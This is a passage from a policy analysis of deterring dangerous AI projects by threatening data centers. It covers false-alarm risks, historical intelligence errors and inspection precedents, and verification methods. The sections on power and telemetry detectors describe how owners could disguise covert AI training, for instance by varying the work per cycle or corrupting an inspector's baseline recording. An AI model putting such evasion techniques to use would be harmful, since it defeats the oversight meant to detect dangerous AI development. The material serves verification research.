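An owner can also make a campus harder to damage. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller lists the main options as intercepting attacks, concealing targets, hardening them, and building spare capacity so that no single loss is crippling. He observes that most of these measures give a state little new power to attack others, so they should be less alarming than an ordinary military buildup.

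Hendrycks and Khoja are more suspicious of hardening. They argue that if a rival hardens its AI projects and rejects demands for transparency and negotiation, even after milder acts of sabotage, other states will have ample confirmation that its intentions are belligerent. Delaney likewise lists hardened data centers and distributed training among the policies that someone who wants the United States to race ahead might favor.

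A size trigger would make that inference unreliable, because any company with a flagged campus would want to protect it, whatever it used the campus for. Without a trigger, unusually heavy fortification might be a useful clue, since Mueller expects private companies to resist the expense unless they are convinced they need it. The threat would convince them, so fortification would lose most of its value as a clue. The strikes in the Gulf have probably made it less useful already.

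Some researchers nevertheless want more protection for AI infrastructure. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening it, and having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also makes resilience central to deterring conflict over AI.

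By Jervis's reasoning, a state is less likely to attack on weak evidence if it can survive being wrong about its rival. The most important kind of resilience is therefore the threatening state's own ability to withstand a rival's advanced AI. Hardening a campus in the rival's territory does not improve that ability, but Mazarr's plan addresses it by also covering cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and disaster recovery.

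#### Adding essential services

Mueller notes that a state can place possible targets near civilians to make an attack on those targets look more likely to cause escalation. A data center campus that runs hospital records, payments or emergency services would have some of the same protection, even if no one lived nearby. Cloud companies already have commercial reasons to host many customers' workloads at one site.

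The threat of attack would give companies another reason to host essential customers, and a dangerous project would benefit from this at least as much as an ordinary business. A long list of such customers would then be weaker evidence that a campus was harmless. Attacking a harmless campus would also do more harm if essential customers relied on it, so the state would need better evidence before attacking, even though the customer list had become less reliable.

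### Remote sites

Supporters of MAIM, by contrast, want to keep data centers away from civilians. Arnold explains that the proposal would place them in rural areas where a rival could attack them without killing large numbers of people. Delaney adds that keeping them away from critical military and civilian infrastructure would lower the risk of escalation.

Many companies already build data centers in remote places because they need power and land. OpenAI's Abilene campus is in west Texas, and several of China's largest known AI campuses are in Inner Mongolia. From above, these campuses could resemble the secret desert compound that Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine.

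A campus's distance from cities is therefore weak evidence of whether it houses a weapons project. Colossus 2, the largest known AI campus, is in Memphis. If governments adopted MAIM's advice, ordinary campuses would be remote more often, and location would be even weaker evidence.

Moving a data center campus away from a city protects the city's residents from an attack on it, but not the campus's users, who may live anywhere. A government that counted only the people living nearby would underestimate the harm from a false alarm, so a remote campus might look like a safer target than it is.

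### The search of the Yinhe in 1993

The United States had already learned how hard it is to judge purpose from a distance. In July 1993, it told China that the Chinese container ship Yinhe was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride to Iran. Both chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, but thiodiglycol can also be made into mustard gas, and thionyl chloride can be used to make nerve agents. American officials said the intelligence came from several sources.

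American forces tracked the ship, and Washington pressed governments in the region not to let it dock. The Yinhe waited in international waters for about three weeks. China said it had investigated and found neither chemical aboard, but the United States did not accept this. The governments eventually agreed that Saudi officials would search the ship at the port of Dammam with American experts present. The inspectors finished in early September and found neither chemical.

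The United States accepted the result but refused to apologize or pay compensation, arguing that it had acted in good faith. It has never published the full intelligence, so the reason for the error remains unclear. Chinese accounts accuse the Americans of interfering with the ship's satellite navigation, but the United States has not confirmed this. Chinese commentators still cite the incident as a national humiliation and as a reason for China to have its own navigation satellites, although the Chinese military had other reasons to want them.

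The Americans knew where the Yinhe was but were wrong about what it carried. An analyst can likewise see a large data center without knowing what it is used for. Inspectors could settle the question about the ship in days by opening its containers, but a data center would be harder to search, and its owner would worry about losing trade secrets.

### The strike on Al-Shifa in 1998

The United States once attacked a Sudanese factory on suspicion. On August 7, 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. On August 20, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum and hit al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan. The attack on the plant killed one person and injured several others.

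The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had collected near the plant. American officials said the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They also alleged that Osama bin Laden had financial links to the plant through Sudan's military industries, and that the plant's managers had contacts with Iraq's chemical weapons program. At first, officials said they knew of no ordinary medicines made there.

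The plant made medicines for people and animals and supplied a substantial share of Sudan's needs. It also had a contract to send veterinary medicine to Iraq under a United Nations program. The businessman Salah Idris had bought the plant about five months before the strike, and American officials had not known that he owned it. The United States froze his bank accounts after the strike but released the money in 1999 when he challenged the freeze in court.

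The soil sample remains in dispute. A chemist whom Idris hired found no trace of EMPTA in samples from the ruins, but that did not prove the chemical had never been there. Other specialists suggested that the laboratory might have mistaken a pesticide residue for EMPTA. The United States did not release its sample for independent testing and opposed Sudan's request for a United Nations investigation. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that President Clinton and his senior advisers still thought the strike had been right, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

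Idris never received compensation for the plant. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by its owners, ruling that courts could not review the president's decision to attack it. Werner Daum, who was Germany's ambassador to Sudan at the time of the attack, later guessed that the loss of medicines had caused tens of thousands of deaths, but no study has confirmed a figure.

The strike also destroyed much of the evidence that could have settled the argument. An attack on a data center could also destroy the records of what its chips had been used for. The attacker could then keep believing it had stopped a dangerous project, and the owner would have trouble proving otherwise.

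These two cases show that the response affects how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can correct it. The search of the Yinhe caused weeks of delay and lasting resentment but established what the ship was carrying. After the strike on Al-Shifa, people argued for years about whether the intelligence had been right. Two cases are too few to show how often intelligence agencies make such mistakes.

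### The RAND critique

In March 2025, the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that MAIM itself would make this kind of mistake more likely, a case Mazarr restates in his later essay. They said a state would have to act on unreliable intelligence with no obvious point at which to attack, so each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

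Their other objections concern whether the threat could work. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state might also race ahead, hoping to get superintelligence before its rival attacked. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND critique adds that giving up an AI program leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the state has little reason to give it up.

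A size trigger would answer one of these objections by giving governments an obvious threshold for acting, but they would still be unsure what the rival was doing. That could make the balance more dangerous, because a government may find it easier to attack on weak evidence if a rule calls for it.

A response tied to a number is also easy to automate. Arnold mentions that a state's sabotage plans might activate automatically after a false alarm. Mueller notes that automating retaliation is the ultimate way to make it credible, and compares this to a doomsday machine. With a size trigger, an automatic response could begin because an analyst changed an assumption about which chips a building contained.

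Arnold also worries about the spying that deterrence requires. Botched espionage missions almost led to dangerous escalation during the Cold War, and agents who measure a rival's progress might also steal the secrets needed to overtake it. A rival could respond with more secrecy or with false information that understated its progress. A size trigger would strengthen the incentives for secrecy and spying, since companies would want to hide how many chips they had and the threatening state would need to find out.

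### How much of the danger comes from the race

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of sabotage threats as coercive, arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and that the states threatening to stop it are defending themselves.

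How governments respond to the trigger depends partly on how frightened they already are. Mazarr finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat so far. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the United States reach advanced AI first and then put the technology to better use itself. If they are right, a size trigger could create a confrontation that the race alone would not have produced, at least for now.

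Stokes's September 2026 report, which urged Washington to plan for strikes on Chinese data centers, suggests that some former officials take the danger of losing the AI race very seriously. If governments came to share that fear, they would probably watch the largest campuses and prepare to sabotage them even without a size trigger, so the trigger would add less risk.

How much suspicion a trigger adds also depends on its threshold. At 1 million H100e, a Chinese trigger would flag only Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene. Chinese intelligence services would almost certainly be interested in both already, so most of the suspicion would come from the race. At 100,000 H100e, the trigger would flag at least 25 American sites, including many that would not attract special concern individually, so most of the added tension would come from the choice of threshold.

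The trigger changes a state's behavior least if a flag leads only to spying, which would probably happen anyway. It changes behavior much more if the state has promised sabotage, because an overestimate like the one at Zhangbei could then lead to an attack before anyone corrected it.

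## Cutting false alarms with further evidence

A state can reduce false alarms with a two-stage rule. When a site exceeds the size threshold, the state opens an inquiry, which may include an inspection. It applies pressure only if the inquiry finds evidence of a destabilizing AI project or the rival refuses to take part. Since size alone never leads to sabotage, the precision of the threat depends on the inquiry.

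In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list steps for an inspecting party that has ambiguous evidence about a site. It can first ask for clarification, then concentrate its analysts, satellites and technical tests on that site. If doubts remain, it can ask for more access than the rules normally allow. In an extreme case, it can demand that the owner switch off some clusters during the investigation. They note that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings at a nuclear plant by calling for a slow and costly recount of the plant's nuclear material.

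Those steps assume an agreement that gives one side a right to inspect. A state that has only announced a threat has no such right, so it needs its rival's consent for most of the second stage.

### One flagged campus

If the United States adopted a two-stage rule with a threshold of 100,000 H100e, the only known Chinese site above it would be VNET's campus in Ulanqab, with an estimated 123,000 H100e.

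American officials would first ask Beijing which chips the campus holds and how many are running. The answer might be enough to withdraw the flag. Epoch AI's estimate assumes full racks, but if only 76 percent were full, as reported for the area around Huawei's Horinger campus, the total would be about 93,000 H100e.

If the campus did exceed the threshold, analysts would next ask who uses it. VNET might name ByteDance, the suspected tenant, and say that the chips are used to recommend videos and run chatbots. Analysts could compare this with ByteDance's customer numbers, Chinese chip sales and intelligence reports. If the explanation didn't match this evidence, they could ask to install meters or send inspectors. Pressure, such as new export restrictions on the owner, would follow only if these checks pointed to a destabilizing project or if China refused the checks and offered no alternative.

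The delay is useful because it allows time to correct errors. Epoch AI corrected its overestimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei campus within weeks, probably before a diplomatic exchange about the campus could have finished.

### Declarations of sites and chips

Seismologists who watch for nuclear tests face a problem similar to that posed by commercial data centers, because mining companies set off explosions large enough for distant instruments to record. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, deals with this partly through voluntary notices. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty's Protocol asks states to report any single chemical explosion equivalent to 300 tonnes of TNT or more. The United States said it intended to supply this information. A law on the Department of Justice Canada website would make such notices compulsory in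 Canada, but that provision is not in force.

A seismologist can compare a suspicious signal with the time and place of a reported blast. If no report explains the signal, the test-ban treaty provides other ways to investigate. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) describes a worldwide network of sensors and a procedure by which a state can request an on-site inspection to clarify what happened. States cannot yet request inspections because the treaty has not entered into force.

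Governments could set up a similar register for large data centers, listing each site's location, owner, chips, power capacity and main users. Analysts could then check a flagged site against its entry. The comparison with mining is imperfect because a blast is over in seconds, while an owner can change a data center's use the day after declaring it.

An inspector would also have to check that the declarations are true. One method is to have the owner record the work its chips do, then repeat a random sample of that work on a trusted computer and compare the results. Even accurate records can fail to match, partly because AI models choose words at random and partly because rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic. Baker and colleagues identify six such obstacles and a way to remove each, such as recording the random numbers the model used. They estimate that storing the records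 would add about 0.01 percent to the cost of running the model. Privacy may be a bigger problem, since some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep any of their data.

### Customers and staff

Contracts, revenue and user numbers can show whether a company has enough business to need its chips. No published study measures how often this evidence would correctly clear a site. The evidence would also do little to expose a company that has millions of real customers but uses a tenth of its chips for something else.

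Employees may know what those chips are doing. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs, interviews and espionage as three separate ways to learn from them. All three need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The number of people to watch may be small. An owner might need help from hardware security researchers to defeat monitoring equipment, and an academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that there are 100 to 200 such researchers in the United States.

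Baker and colleagues also describe a way for employees to check their company's declarations. An employee would read the claims about her own work on a computer supervised by representatives of both sides, in a room where neither side could see the screen. This would make it harder for her employer to intimidate her, and the foreign representative would not learn the company's secrets.

Intelligence recursion makes these methods less reliable, because AI systems do the research and fewer people need to know about it. But staffing records might then provide a clue. If a company's computing for research kept growing while its researchers left or moved to other work, an inspector would have reason to ask who was designing the experiments. Ordinary automation could produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone would not justify an accusation.

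### Power and network patterns

Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns. In large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. On a single chip, the step that updates the model's weights also causes a brief dip in power. Four papers from 2026 tested whether an inspector could detect training from such patterns.

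*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including temperature and memory use, from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, so the owner's software could not falsify the readings. Both papers trained a detector on labeled examples to distinguish AI training from other work.

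Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also put a probe on one H200 but recorded only permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different, so his detector did not have to anticipate how an owner might disguise training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to study a meter on a whole data center's power supply.

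| Study | Overall result | False alarms | Result against the best disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 3.06% of other work | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | Included in the accuracy figure | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of training detected | 1 in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training detected | 1% of five-minute periods | 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day |

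Even these low error rates could produce many false alarms across a campus. If each of 100,000 chips set off one false alarm every 8.8 hours, an inspector would receive about 11,000 an hour. That figure is rough, since Kimpson recorded only one false alarm, on an idle chip. Even so, an inspector would have to combine readings from many chips or over a long period before accusing anyone.

In the simulated data center, Kimpson and colleagues reduced false alarms by adding up the evidence from successive five-minute periods. A false alarm rate of 1 percent for each period would mean about three false alarms a day, but their test produced only three in 2,000 simulated days. It still caught 87 percent of training runs that used the best disguise, which was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. In a small experiment, that disguise also required 93 percent more computing to train an equally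 good model.

An owner could also corrupt the recording of permitted work that Kimpson's detector relies on, by secretly training a model while the inspector is recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the detector missed all the training in one of his disguised runs. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the inspector would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

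Innocent companies could also come under suspicion. Some inference has a regular cycle much like training's, for example when a company tests a model on a large batch of questions. Kimpson and colleagues warn that this could set off the data center meter. Batteries that smooth a site's power use would instead hide the cycle, and an owner might install them simply to protect the grid.

None of these studies tested a Huawei chip. If the VNET campus uses Ascend 910Cs, as Epoch AI assumes, inspectors would first have to make new recordings there. Rahman and Tajdari found that a detector built for one type of Nvidia data center chip was usually more than 90 percent accurate on another, but this is weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a different company's chips.

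Network traffic has had less testing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) note that communication between the chips in a server may not distinguish training from inference, because both can spread work across several chips. They also doubt that inspectors could rely on the number of chips in each job. A government or company that controls a whole campus can split a large job into small ones that look harmless.

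#### How much work a power meter could miss

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that electricity use alone puts only a weak limit on hidden work, even when the declared work appears to account for all of it. The energy a calculation needs depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's settings. An owner can run the declared work efficiently, let an inspector assume it was inefficient, and use the remaining electricity for hidden work.

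In tests on Nvidia A100 chips, the meter could not, in the worst case, rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid work equal to at least 41 percent of capacity. The upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent under the strictest conditions, which included letting the inspector repeat the declared work with the chip at a known setting.

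Even 5.9 percent is a lot of computing at the largest sites. If the same limit applied to Colossus 2, its owner could hide about 87,000 H100e, slightly more than the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus.

### Controls on the chips

A chip could keep a secure record of its work or refuse to do certain kinds of work. *How to Catch a GPU* includes proposals for licenses that a chip needs to keep running, limits on how fast chips can exchange data, and remote shutdown. Scher and Thiergart discuss a network that lets data pass through a model's layers in only one direction. This would obstruct training, which also has to send corrections backward, but it would probably require custom equipment.

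Some chips already have features that protect the software they run, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the tamper-resistant monitoring an inspector would need did not yet exist. Rahman and Tajdari assume such protection in their accuracy figures for cases where the chip's owner is being monitored. Existing chips might also need replacing. The United States would have little reason to trust controls that Huawei had built into its chips, and China would be just as suspicious of Nvidia's.

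### Human inspection at Kumchang-ri

Most proposals therefore still depend on people, and seven of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares include on-site inspectors. The US inspection of a suspected nuclear site at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, shows what a visit can establish and how long it can take to arrange.

The suspicion came from evidence Americans had gathered from a distance. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the military construction crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was digging there. The amount of soil removed suggested a space big enough for a reactor or a plant to process reactor fuel, and nearby dams and a pipeline could have been part of a cooling system.

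An American delegation held 12 hours of talks in Pyongyang in November 1998 and left without acceptable terms, according to the Los Angeles Times article *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. North Korea at first insisted that the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans see it. The two sides reached an agreement on March 16, 1999. NTI reported that North Korea accepted food aid of about the same value instead of cash, and that the World Food Program and other groups delivered the 600,000 tons. The United States also offered a program to help North Koreans grow potatoes. The Arms Control Association noted that Washington insisted the food was purely humanitarian.

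Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the State Department's account of the visit. A team of fourteen, including technical experts, visited the site from May 20 to May 22 and found a large complex of empty tunnels. According to FAS, the American government concluded in June that almost all the tunnels were still bare rock and that their size and layout made them unsuitable for a plutonium reactor.

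North Korea had months to remove any equipment. But Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that construction had not reached the stage where anyone would expect to find it. A second team visited in May 2000 and found the site unchanged, according to Washington File's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

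Inspecting a data center would be harder. Inspectors could count the chips, which might settle whether the VNET campus exceeded the threshold, but they could not see what the chips were calculating, and the owner could change the workload before they arrived. Arranging the visit might also take too long, because Hendrycks expects an intelligence recursion to take months, and about six months passed between the failed talks in Pyongyang and the inspection.

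A right to inspect could also become a way to harass competitors or steal their technology. The nuclear test ban treaty has a section on frivolous or abusive inspection requests (CTBTO, 2023), and governments that agreed to data center inspections would probably want a similar safeguard.

### Automated inspection

Automated inspection could examine a company's work without showing it to anyone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors (2026)* proposes a device that intercepts all data entering and leaving a data center. For each piece of data, it would record the time and a hash, a short code that changes if the data change. If an inspector later asked what the chips had been doing, the owner would have to produce declared work that matched the hashes. The inspector would not need to store the customers' questions or the company's models.

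Someone still has to check the work behind the hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a small computing cluster that both sides guard, using programs that report only whether the work complied with the rules. A yes-or-no answer reveals very little, while a report of a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm or some customer data.

The device is still a schematic design, so it has no measured error rate. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies such inspections would need.

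### When inference is AI research

Even a perfect test for training would not detect an intelligence recursion, because AI systems run inference when they do research. If meters at the VNET campus showed only inference, American officials still would not know whether the models there were serving ByteDance's users or designing their own successors. The test would also raise a false alarm about recursion at a company training an ordinary commercial model.

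Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they discuss, partly because developers increasingly use inference to produce training data. Scher and colleagues designed their draft agreement mainly to control training, but they acknowledge that AI able to automate much of AI development would also require controls on inference, which would be more intrusive.

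An inspector looking for a recursion would have to examine the content of the work. In principle, a program on a jointly guarded cluster could sort a sample of that work into customer requests and AI research. But customers also use AI models to write software and run machine-learning experiments, so the two categories would overlap. The program would also need a rule for how much human direction research must have to be acceptable. None of these papers tests such a program, so evidence of a recursion would have to come mostly from employees and spies.

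### The circularity objection

The two-stage rule has to overcome an objection that Abecassis raises to MAIM. A state would threaten its rival to obtain inspections, but it would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. In his essay for MIRI, he considers solving this by threatening assets with no clear link to dangerous AI until the rival allows inspections. He thinks this would be unprecedented, that states would have reason to resist it as blackmail, and that any information obtained this way would need close scrutiny.

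A state can avoid part of the circularity by starting with evidence that does not require consent. Satellites can find a large campus, and Baker and colleagues think intelligence agencies may be able to investigate it without the other side's help. The state can then ask the other government about the campus. A government whose campus is innocent has a reason to answer, because it wants the flag withdrawn. Scher and colleagues similarly propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding stricter controls later, as past arms control agreements did. At Kumchang-ri, the United States began with intelligence and gained access through a negotiation in which North Korea also got something it wanted.

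Shared interest does not help with a government that is hiding a recursion, since it has nothing to gain from an honest answer. But under the two-stage rule, a government faces pressure for refusing an inspection as well as for the project itself, and its rival can see the refusal without inspecting anything. This removes the circularity, but it also puts pressure on anyone who refuses for an innocent reason.

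### Refusal by an innocent company

Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation. That is reasonable when a state has agreed to inspections and then blocks them. A company that never agreed to inspections may refuse because an inspector could copy its models, see its customers' data or learn how it gets its chips. A Chinese company that had obtained restricted Nvidia chips would have a strong motive to keep American inspectors out, even if it used the chips only for a chatbot. The company's government might also forbid it to cooperate.

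A refusal to be inspected reveals more when innocent companies rarely refuse. In the earlier case of one destabilizing project among 40 flagged sites, suppose that 90 percent of such projects would refuse an inspection. If 60 percent of innocent owners would also refuse, a refusal raises the probability that a site houses a destabilizing project only from 2.5 to 3.7 percent. If a method that protected trade secrets reduced innocent refusals to 10 percent, a refusal would raise it to about 19 percent. These refusal rates are assumptions, but the example shows that protecting a company's secrets also helps the inspector.

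The threatening state should therefore offer several ways to answer. A company that won't admit foreign inspectors might accept a meter on its power supply, a count of its chips by a neutral country, or interviews with a few employees. If the company refused all of these, the case for pressure would be stronger, though 19 percent would still be weak grounds for sabotage.
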